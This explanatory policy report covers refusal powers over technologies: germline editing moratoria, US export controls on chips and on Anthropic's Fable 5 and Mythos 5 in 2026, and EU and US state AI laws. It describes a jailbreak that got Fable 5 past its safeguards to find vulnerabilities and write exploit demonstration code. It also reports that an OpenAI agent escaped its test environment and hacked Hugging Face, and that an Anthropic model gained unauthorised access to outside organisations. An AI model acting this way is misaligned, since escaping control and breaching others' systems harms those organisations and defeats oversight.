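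In May 2025 three organisations of gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year global moratorium. One of them, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025), cited the lack of evidence for safety, the small number of uses that have no alternative, and the absence of global ethical consensus. Many of the organisations' members develop treatments for existing patients, so they also have an interest in avoiding a scandal that might turn the public against all gene editing. The statement has no legal force (BioNews, *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*).

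Ten years may be too short by the organisations' own estimate. According to Undark, they wrote in the accompanying editorial that they expected fully understanding the risks to take "much more than a decade" of research.

### Companies test the ban

By the end of 2025, several American start-ups were pursuing embryo editing. The largest known investment was the $30 million announced by Preventive's founder, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *A third start-up joins the race to create ethically-acceptable CRISPR babies* (2025). In November 2025, the three organisations reaffirmed their call for a moratorium in response to reports about such companies. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. One of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics to pursue the same aim.

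The technique is also improving. In June 2026 scientists at Columbia University reported that they had used base editing on human embryos without the chromosomal abnormalities that earlier methods caused (Brown 2026, *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies*). They did not intend the embryos for pregnancies. The biologist Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, praised the research but called for a temporary moratorium on heritable editing because the science was moving so quickly. Each such advance weakens a moratorium that rests mainly on safety but leaves the objections about inequality and pressure on parents unchanged.

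The United States has not relaxed its prohibition so far. In August 2025, some observers told NPR (2025) that the Trump administration might do so, given its support for deregulation and IVF. But the House kept the budget clause in the spending bill it passed in June 2026, and in late September Stein (2026) still described the practice as illegal.

Hurlbut credits the clause with having "held a line", and the companies' behaviour gives his view some support, since they probably wouldn't look for ways around a ban that didn't constrain them. Manhattan Genomics campaigned to revise the clause. Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to unapproved treatments, as a way around it, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. That route looks doubtful because state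 law can't override a federal prohibition, and the federal Right to Try law covers only drugs that have completed a phase I trial, and the clause prevents such trials. The clause has not yet had to stop a product that was otherwise ready, though, because nobody has shown that embryo editing is safe enough for a pregnancy.

A national ban is less effective against a company that can move abroad. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive was considering work in the United Arab Emirates, one of the five countries in the 2020 survey whose bans allowed exceptions. Preventive denied working towards a baby and described its research as preclinical, according to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*. A co-founder of another start-up, Bootstrap Bio, has suggested running gene-editing trials on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated economic zone in Honduras. Berry estimated that a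 well-funded group could implant edited embryos abroad within one to two years.

### How each refusal would end

| Refusal | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 summit statement | Nobody | Researchers resolve the safety problems and society broadly agrees on the use |
| Oviedo Convention, Article 13 | Countries that ratified it | They amend the treaty or leave it |
| National bans | People and clinics in the country | The legislature repeals the ban or makes an exception |
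| US budget clause | The FDA, and anyone who needs its permission for a trial | It lapses unless Congress renews it |
| 2019 call | Only countries that make the pledge | After about five years, country by country and use by use, if the other conditions are met |
| 2025 call | Nobody | After ten years |

An expiry date forces people to reconsider a ban, but the evidence they need may not be ready by then. Lifting the ban only when certain conditions are met avoids that problem, but a condition as vague as societal consensus can keep the ban in place indefinitely or let almost anyone declare it over.

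The American clause has an expiry date but sets no conditions for lifting it. If Congress left it out of a spending bill, the FDA could consider applications again without any finding that embryo editing had become safe or that the public had accepted it. The agency would then judge each trial under ordinary drug law, which doesn't require societal consensus.

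## What do export controls refuse, and how did they take a frontier model off the market in 2026?

An export licence decides who may receive a technology, not whether it should be on the market at all. A chip that an American company may not ship to Shanghai is still legal to sell in Texas. But in June 2026, the US Commerce Department's use of export law took two of the world's most capable AI models off the market for everyone, including Americans, three days after their release.

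### Lists, licences and presumptions

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president restrict exports to protect national security and support foreign policy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies these restrictions through a *control list* of sensitive items, such as certain machine tools, sensors and computer chips. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, explains that BIS can require a licence to export a listed item, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a country.

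Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, the recipient and the purpose. Most goods can go to most countries without one, but exporting the best AI chips to China requires one. Even an item that needs no licence for ordinary customers may need one if the buyer is on a government blacklist or works for a hostile country's military intelligence service.

BIS announces in advance how it will approach each kind of application. Under a *presumption of approval*, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason not to. Under a *presumption of denial*, they refuse it unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to make an exception. *Case-by-case review* favours neither answer. If officials can't tell whether a Chinese buyer would pass its chips on to the army, they refuse the licence under a presumption of denial but grant it under a presumption of approval.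 BIS can therefore make a control much stricter or looser by changing the presumption, without changing the list or asking Congress.

### Foreign colleagues, private letters and published information

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the *deemed export* rule, under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. An engineer in California may therefore need a licence to give controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague in the same office. The rule doesn't cover releases to permanent residents of the United States.

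BIS can also impose a new licence requirement without changing its public rules. It privately informs one company, in an *"is informed" letter*, that the company now needs a licence for a particular item or customer. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public notice or comment. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Commerce doesn't need their approval to send a letter, S&P Global (2026) reported.

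Export rules generally don't apply to technology and software that are already public. This exclusion exists partly to protect free speech and partly because a licence requirement can't stop a foreign rival from reading something on the open internet. Export law therefore largely doesn't apply to a model's weights once the developer has published them.

### Selling chips to China

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences for the most advanced AI chips sold to China, with a presumption of denial. Nvidia, the leading maker, then designed weaker chips for Chinese customers, including the H20, to stay within the limits. The Trump administration also halted H20 exports in April 2025 but reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

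In December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, and its competitor AMD could sell the comparable MI325X. In return, the US government would receive a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into the regulations by replacing the presumption of denial for these chips with case-by-case review. Nvidia's newer, faster chips stayed under the presumption of denial.

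The exporter must have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips before shipping them, and the Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers. Applications to send the same chips to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial (Covington, *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in a bureau press release that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

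Screening customers may reduce the risk that chips reach the Chinese army, but paying the US government a quarter of the price does not. If the sales were too dangerous before the announcement, the fee didn't make them safer. The administration can reply that it changed its mind about the benefits of selling, which is essentially Kessler's argument. Even so, the fee gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that it is supposed to judge on security grounds.

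BIS has used its new discretion generously. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licence records from December 2025 to May 2026, which a House committee released in November. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. As of July, BIS had added no one to its main blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to a think tank's count in S&P Global.

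But few of the chips had arrived by the summer. The records mark the approvals "Approved, not shipped", and Kessler told Congress in mid-July that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China requires its own import licences for the chips and wants its companies to buy domestic ones. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that the Chinese government had let the first deliveries through, to ByteDance and Tencent. The US had reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. A chip sale needs both governments' consent, and for the H200, China's now seems harder to get.

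### The rule on model weights

The Biden administration also tried to control AI models themselves. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains that the rule gave model weights their own entry on the control list. The entry covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, except those whose developers had published the weights.

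Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. GAO found a year later that the Commerce Department had not taken the steps needed to repeal the rule, though many accounts describe it as repealed. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, but nobody enforced it. GAO also concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

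The rule would have controlled copies of a model. It did not mention typing questions into a model that stays on its developer's computers, which is how most people use frontier models.

### An executive order with two escape clauses

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The announcement led to Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

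Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of how well they can carry out cyberattacks. Federal agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the developers of such models. A developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers might decline to take part in a voluntary scheme, that the definition might cover too few models, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

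The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting, but another clause preserves the powers federal agencies already had by law. Together, these clauses mean that the order created no licensing requirement for AI models but left intact any power the Commerce Department had to impose one under export law. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) warned on 8 June that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking, and Commerce used that discretion four days later.

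### Three days on the market

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

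Amazon took its concerns to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Bessent already knew about Mythos because large American banks planned to use it. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that, until further notice, Anthropic could not give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, without an individual licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Axios' sources said Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

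The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic cut them off too. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. A user's internet address gives a rough location, but it doesn't distinguish a French engineer in Boston from an American one. Suppose a service has 200 million users, half of whom are foreign nationals. A check that blocked 99 percent of the foreigners would still admit a million, and each could count as an unlicensed export. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including some of the people the company might need to fix the problem.

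The shutdown was broader than anything export law could have ordered directly, because Anthropic happened not to check its users' nationality. If it had, it could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans, and an American criminal could have gone on using the jailbreak. A developer that starts verifying nationality before the next such letter will be able to comply without closing its service, so the same legal power may keep less off the market.

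Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic's older models stayed available. The law firm warned customers that they might be using Fable 5 without realising it, because software that sends requests to Anthropic can switch to the newest model automatically.

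### What each side said

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest account of the government's position, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. He thought the jailbreak made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon, and described the export control as a reluctant last resort. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official made a similar complaint about the company's reaction.

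Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It said the flaws this revealed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic doubted that any developer could make a model impossible to jailbreak, and argued that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would halt essentially all new frontier releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed the company in an open letter, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

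Anthropic's later tests support its account. Several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration attack. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but others can easily check it because the models are widely available. The government has published no tests of its own.

However, officials had good reason to take any jailbreak of Fable 5 seriously. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* pointed out that Anthropic itself had judged Mythos 5 too great a cyber risk to release publicly. Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards added, so a jailbreak that broadly disabled them would have given the public roughly what Anthropic was withholding. Commerce had to decide on a Friday afternoon whether the Amazon report described such a jailbreak.

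The two sides also distrusted each other. The Defense Department had been trying since February to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company was fighting this in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export control as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. This doesn't prove that officials acted to punish the company, but a published standard would have made that suspicion easier to test.

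### How the control ended

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had relied on, whether it had held other models to the same standard, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what would persuade the department to lift the requirement and who would decide. Someone applying for drug approval can look up the answers to most such questions in advance.

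Commerce relaxed the control in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), he said he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place". The exemption included foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. They had been offline for 18 days, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 returned only to a set of American organisations.

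By then Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought highly of the old safeguards, whose weakness had supposedly made the order necessary.

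Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary standard for the industry. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale that would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would have scored low on the first of these measures.

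The refusal therefore began without stated conditions but ended with several. The new classifier addressed the jailbreak, but the promises about future models went well beyond it. Anthropic presented these promises as partly a continuation of earlier cooperation, so it is unclear how many of them resulted from government pressure. The company was in a weak position to decline, because its newest products were off the market and there was no published test it could pass to get them back.

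### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. The first lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it knows of no precedent for using this power against all foreigners, including Canadians.

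A more basic difficulty is that Fable 5 never left Anthropic's control. A user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the law did not already cover it.

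Rozenshtein nonetheless considers the government's legal position plausible. Export law defines "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item. If a model writes working code for a cyberattack, its answer could fit that definition, and sending it to a foreigner could be an export. This argument supports restricting particular answers better than it supports banning all access, so to justify a ban the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop the dangerous answers.

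The government could also argue that access lets foreigners extract the technology itself through *distillation*, in which a competitor sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing because the regulations already deal with a similar case. People can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet giving a foreign national that version in the United States is not a deemed export.

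The order stopped ordinary access to the model, where the legal theory is weakest. The theory is strongest for a model's weights, which Anthropic wasn't giving to its users. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order cancelled, but Commerce withdrew it a week later. Such lawsuits are difficult because Congress exempted decisions under the export control act from most of the usual judicial review of federal agencies. A challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

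### GPT-5.6, the framework and the accord

On the day Commerce first relaxed the Anthropic order, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" on social media and said the company was working with the government towards a general release. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, recounts these events and argues that OpenAI had surely noticed what happened to Anthropic.

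Nobody ordered OpenAI to wait. But at a hearing the following week, a member of Congress asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. In what amounted to an implicit threat, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the route in the executive order.

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. In October Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, listed unanswered questions, such as who had access to the framework and whether it stopped developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. A company outside the talks may not be able to find out what participation would involve.

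On 29 September several leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The White House announced on 3 December that six of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Audits and controls concern how a company works, and a voluntary accord can't give an auditor or an official any new legal power to stop a release.

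### Is this licensing?

Under *de facto licensing*, firms wait for government consent that no statute requires. The six features of a refusal help show how far the American arrangements fit this description.

| Feature | Advanced chips for China | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 | Later frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Unlawful without a licence | Unlawful for foreign nationals without a licence | Lawful |
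| Burden of proof | On the exporter, more lightly for some chips since January 2026 | In practice, on Anthropic | Unknown |
| Standard | Published technical limits and conditions | An "unacceptable risk", with no published test | Classified tests decide which models are covered, and the rest is unpublished |
| Decision-maker | BIS, with three other departments | The commerce secretary | The NSA director decides which models are covered, but who clears a release is unknown |
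| Object | Sales to one country | Access by foreign nationals anywhere | The timing of a release and its first users |
| Ending | A change in BIS policy | Withdrawal of the letter, with no published criteria | Informal clearance, or a company's decision to go ahead without it |

The release of GPT-5.6 fits the definition well. OpenAI had a finished product that it was legally free to sell, but it waited about two weeks for officials to agree. This one case and Kessler's remark are fairly good evidence that the government can make a company wait. They are weaker evidence of a settled system, because the framework is secret and outsiders can't tell how often officials have asked for a delay or what happened when they did.

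The arrangement also gives companies less than a licence normally would. A drug company that satisfies the FDA receives a legal right to sell that the agency can't easily take away. Informal clearance gives an AI developer no such protection. Anthropic worked with the US government for weeks before launch to test Fable 5's safeguards, and still received Lutnick's letter three days after launch. A developer that is refused has no published standard to meet and no independent body to appeal to. The public is also worse off than under a real licensing law, because nobody outside the government can tell whether officials examined a model closely or approved it with little scrutiny.

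Secrecy also makes favouritism possible. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that often criticises the administration, imagines officials naming one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but officials who choose in private which organisations get a powerful model first could play favourites this way without breaking any published rule.

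### The government's case, and a power in statute

The government's best argument is speed. Writing a regulation and inviting public comment usually takes months, while an attacker could use a serious jailbreak the same evening. Commerce could legally act immediately, and because the model was on computers its developer controlled, the department could reverse a mistake, which it did in less than three weeks. Kessler told the July hearing that the order followed the government's own evaluation of the risk, "wasn't based on a phone call", and required no review by other departments. He also rejected the idea that more regulation "equates to more national security".

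The need for speed justifies acting first, but it doesn't explain why the department withheld its reasons afterwards. Officials shouldn't publish instructions for a jailbreak, but they could have given Anthropic the evidence in writing. Anthropic says it initially received only verbal evidence. Officials could also have explained their reasons to the House members, who had offered to hold a classified meeting.

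Anthropic supported a government power to refuse both before and after the order. In an essay published days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The company repeated on 12 June that it wanted such a power, within a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This position isn't necessarily selfless, since a firm with a large safety staff may find such a process easier to get through than a smaller rival would.

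The Center for American Progress also accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Bills in Congress would put some version of this into law. The government could still act quickly, but it would have to defend its decision soon afterwards.

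Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubts that release is the right moment for the main check. She told Axios that companies have strong commercial reasons to launch quickly, so any test or approval required before a launch will come under pressure to finish fast. She would have assessors regularly examine the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter. They could then find dangers in an unreleased model that the company was using internally or that a spy might steal.

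## What do AI laws let a regulator refuse?

Most AI laws let a developer release a frontier model without anyone's approval. Where they allow a refusal, it usually covers a particular use of AI or comes after the model is available. The European Union has some of the widest powers in force. California and New York came close to forbidding dangerous releases but settled for transparency rules. Bills before Congress would let a cabinet secretary shut down a model in an emergency.

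### Uses that the European Union bans

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some uses of AI outright. Article 5 prohibits selling or using systems that score people on their social behaviour and lead to their being treated badly in an unrelated part of life. It also bans predicting crimes from a person's profile or personality alone, building face databases by scraping photos from the internet, and reading the emotions of workers or pupils except for medical or safety reasons. A company can't make such a system legal by adding human oversight or improving its accuracy. Legislators have already decided to refuse these uses, so the authorities only have to determine whether a particular system falls under the ban.

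Police may not use live facial recognition to identify people in public places, except to find particular victims or missing persons, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in serious crimes. Even then, a court or an independent authority must authorise each use, and must refuse if the evidence doesn't show that the use is necessary and proportionate. In an emergency, police can start without authorisation, but they must apply for it within 24 hours, and must stop and delete everything if they are refused. This is probably the closest the Act comes to medicines approval, because the use is unlawful until someone with the power to refuse has looked at the evidence. But a refusal applies only to one police operation, and the software can still be sold.

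On 2 December 2026 the EU added a ban on systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Under the new wording, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), nobody may sell a system whose purpose is to make such images, such as a "nudification" app. A general image generator is banned only if users can readily make the images with it and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The same article therefore bans one kind of product outright and sets conditions on the other.

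Breaking the new ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, according to EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps comes into force* (2026). A year after the older bans took effect in February 2025, no authority had announced any action under them, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A 2026 European Commission report suggests this was partly because the rules on enforcing the bans applied only from August 2026 and countries were still choosing the authorities responsible.

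The bans also apply only within the EU. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that companies can still export the prohibited systems. American chip controls have the opposite gap, since they apply only to exports.

### High-risk systems

The Act calls a second group of systems *high-risk*. This group includes software that screens job applicants, grades exams or decides who gets credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Their providers must manage the risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and pass a *conformity assessment*, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements.

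The provider carries out this assessment itself for most of the uses the Act lists. An outside body must check some biometric systems and some products, but against the same requirements. Nobody decides whether society would be better off without software that screens job applicants. National authorities can later order a system off the market if it breaks the rules, and can demand changes to one that follows the rules but turns out to be dangerous.

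These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records that the Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Providers who follow such standards are presumed to comply with the requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says that the European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published only one standard.

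The missing standards delayed the duty to assess, so the listed uses remain lawful without an assessment until the end of 2027, and the products have stayed on sale. By contrast, a medicines regulator that lacked a test method would normally have to keep the product off the market.

### General-purpose models, from a question to a recall

Frontier models fall under a separate chapter on *general-purpose* models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Their developers don't need approval before releasing them in the EU. Developers of the most advanced models must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, but don't have to wait for an answer. They must also assess and reduce *systemic risks*, such as serious harm to public health or security across the EU.

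Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act give it three powers, which *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes as designed to escalate. Under Article 91, the office can demand documents, such as technical descriptions and safety test results.

If the documents aren't enough, the office can test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the access the Commission can ask for, including the model's weights and any access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging, so that the company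 can't see what the testers tried.

The last step is in the European Commission's *Article 93*, which lets the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict the availability of, withdraw or recall the model. The text appears to require an earlier evaluation only for a request to reduce a risk. A provider can instead offer commitments, and the Commission may make them binding and close the case.

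The Commission doesn't have to accept such an offer, so Article 93 seems to qualify as a power to refuse. The Commission could ask for a model's withdrawal even if the developer had agreed to every known safeguard. In practice, it would have to explain why withdrawal was necessary when the developer had offered something milder. The developer would have a good argument in court if the milder measure worked, but a much weaker one if no known safeguard did.

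If a provider doesn't comply with the request, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion would face a maximum fine of €1.2 billion. If it expected a model to earn €2 billion in profit in the EU, it could still make money by defying the Commission, at least until a second fine. A large company would probably comply anyway, because it has other business in Europe to protect. But a company can weigh a fine against its profits, which makes the fine a weaker threat than the criminal penalties for selling an unapproved drug.

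The July regulation adds a power closer to an order. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can impose interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It could therefore block a model before release. However, it would first need preliminary evidence that the developer had broken the Act, so it couldn't use this power against a dangerous model whose developer had complied. A company might also argue that the Commission exceeded its powers, since the articles it relied on mainly concern procedure.

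### How far the Commission has gone

The Commission has not announced any restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model. Its public enforcement has so far been limited to the first step, formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. They went to more than 30 companies, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

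When a journalist asked in September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

Those incidents also exposed a possible gap in the EU AI Act. During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office questioned both companies after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). But Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face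 first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If that exclusion applies, the Commission could recall a model already on the market but would have no clear power over an unreleased one, even after it had broken into another company.

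The AI Office is small for the job. McNeil reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026) that its enforcement team had 38 people. Christoph cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A recall would also be a diplomatic problem, since the most capable models are American. President Trump had threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

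However, the Commission's new powers may already have changed how companies behave. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, weeks before the Commission could have compelled it to. But Anthropic was also negotiating with the US government that month and may have had other reasons to agree.

### What California and New York dropped

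Two American states came closer than the EU to explicitly banning dangerous releases. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. It would have forbidden a developer to release such a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

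Under SB 1047, developers would have judged the risk of their own models, without needing an agency's approval. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that judged wrongly, so the burden of proof would have been on the state, whereas a drug company has to convince the FDA. But the bill would still have barred a developer from releasing a model if its best safeguards left an unreasonable risk.

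Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, from the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each, but SB 53 does not include the vetoed bill's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

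Within a few months, New York also dropped a proposed ban on deploying high-risk models. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. These removed the ban and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

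| | SB 1047 and the first RAISE bill | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
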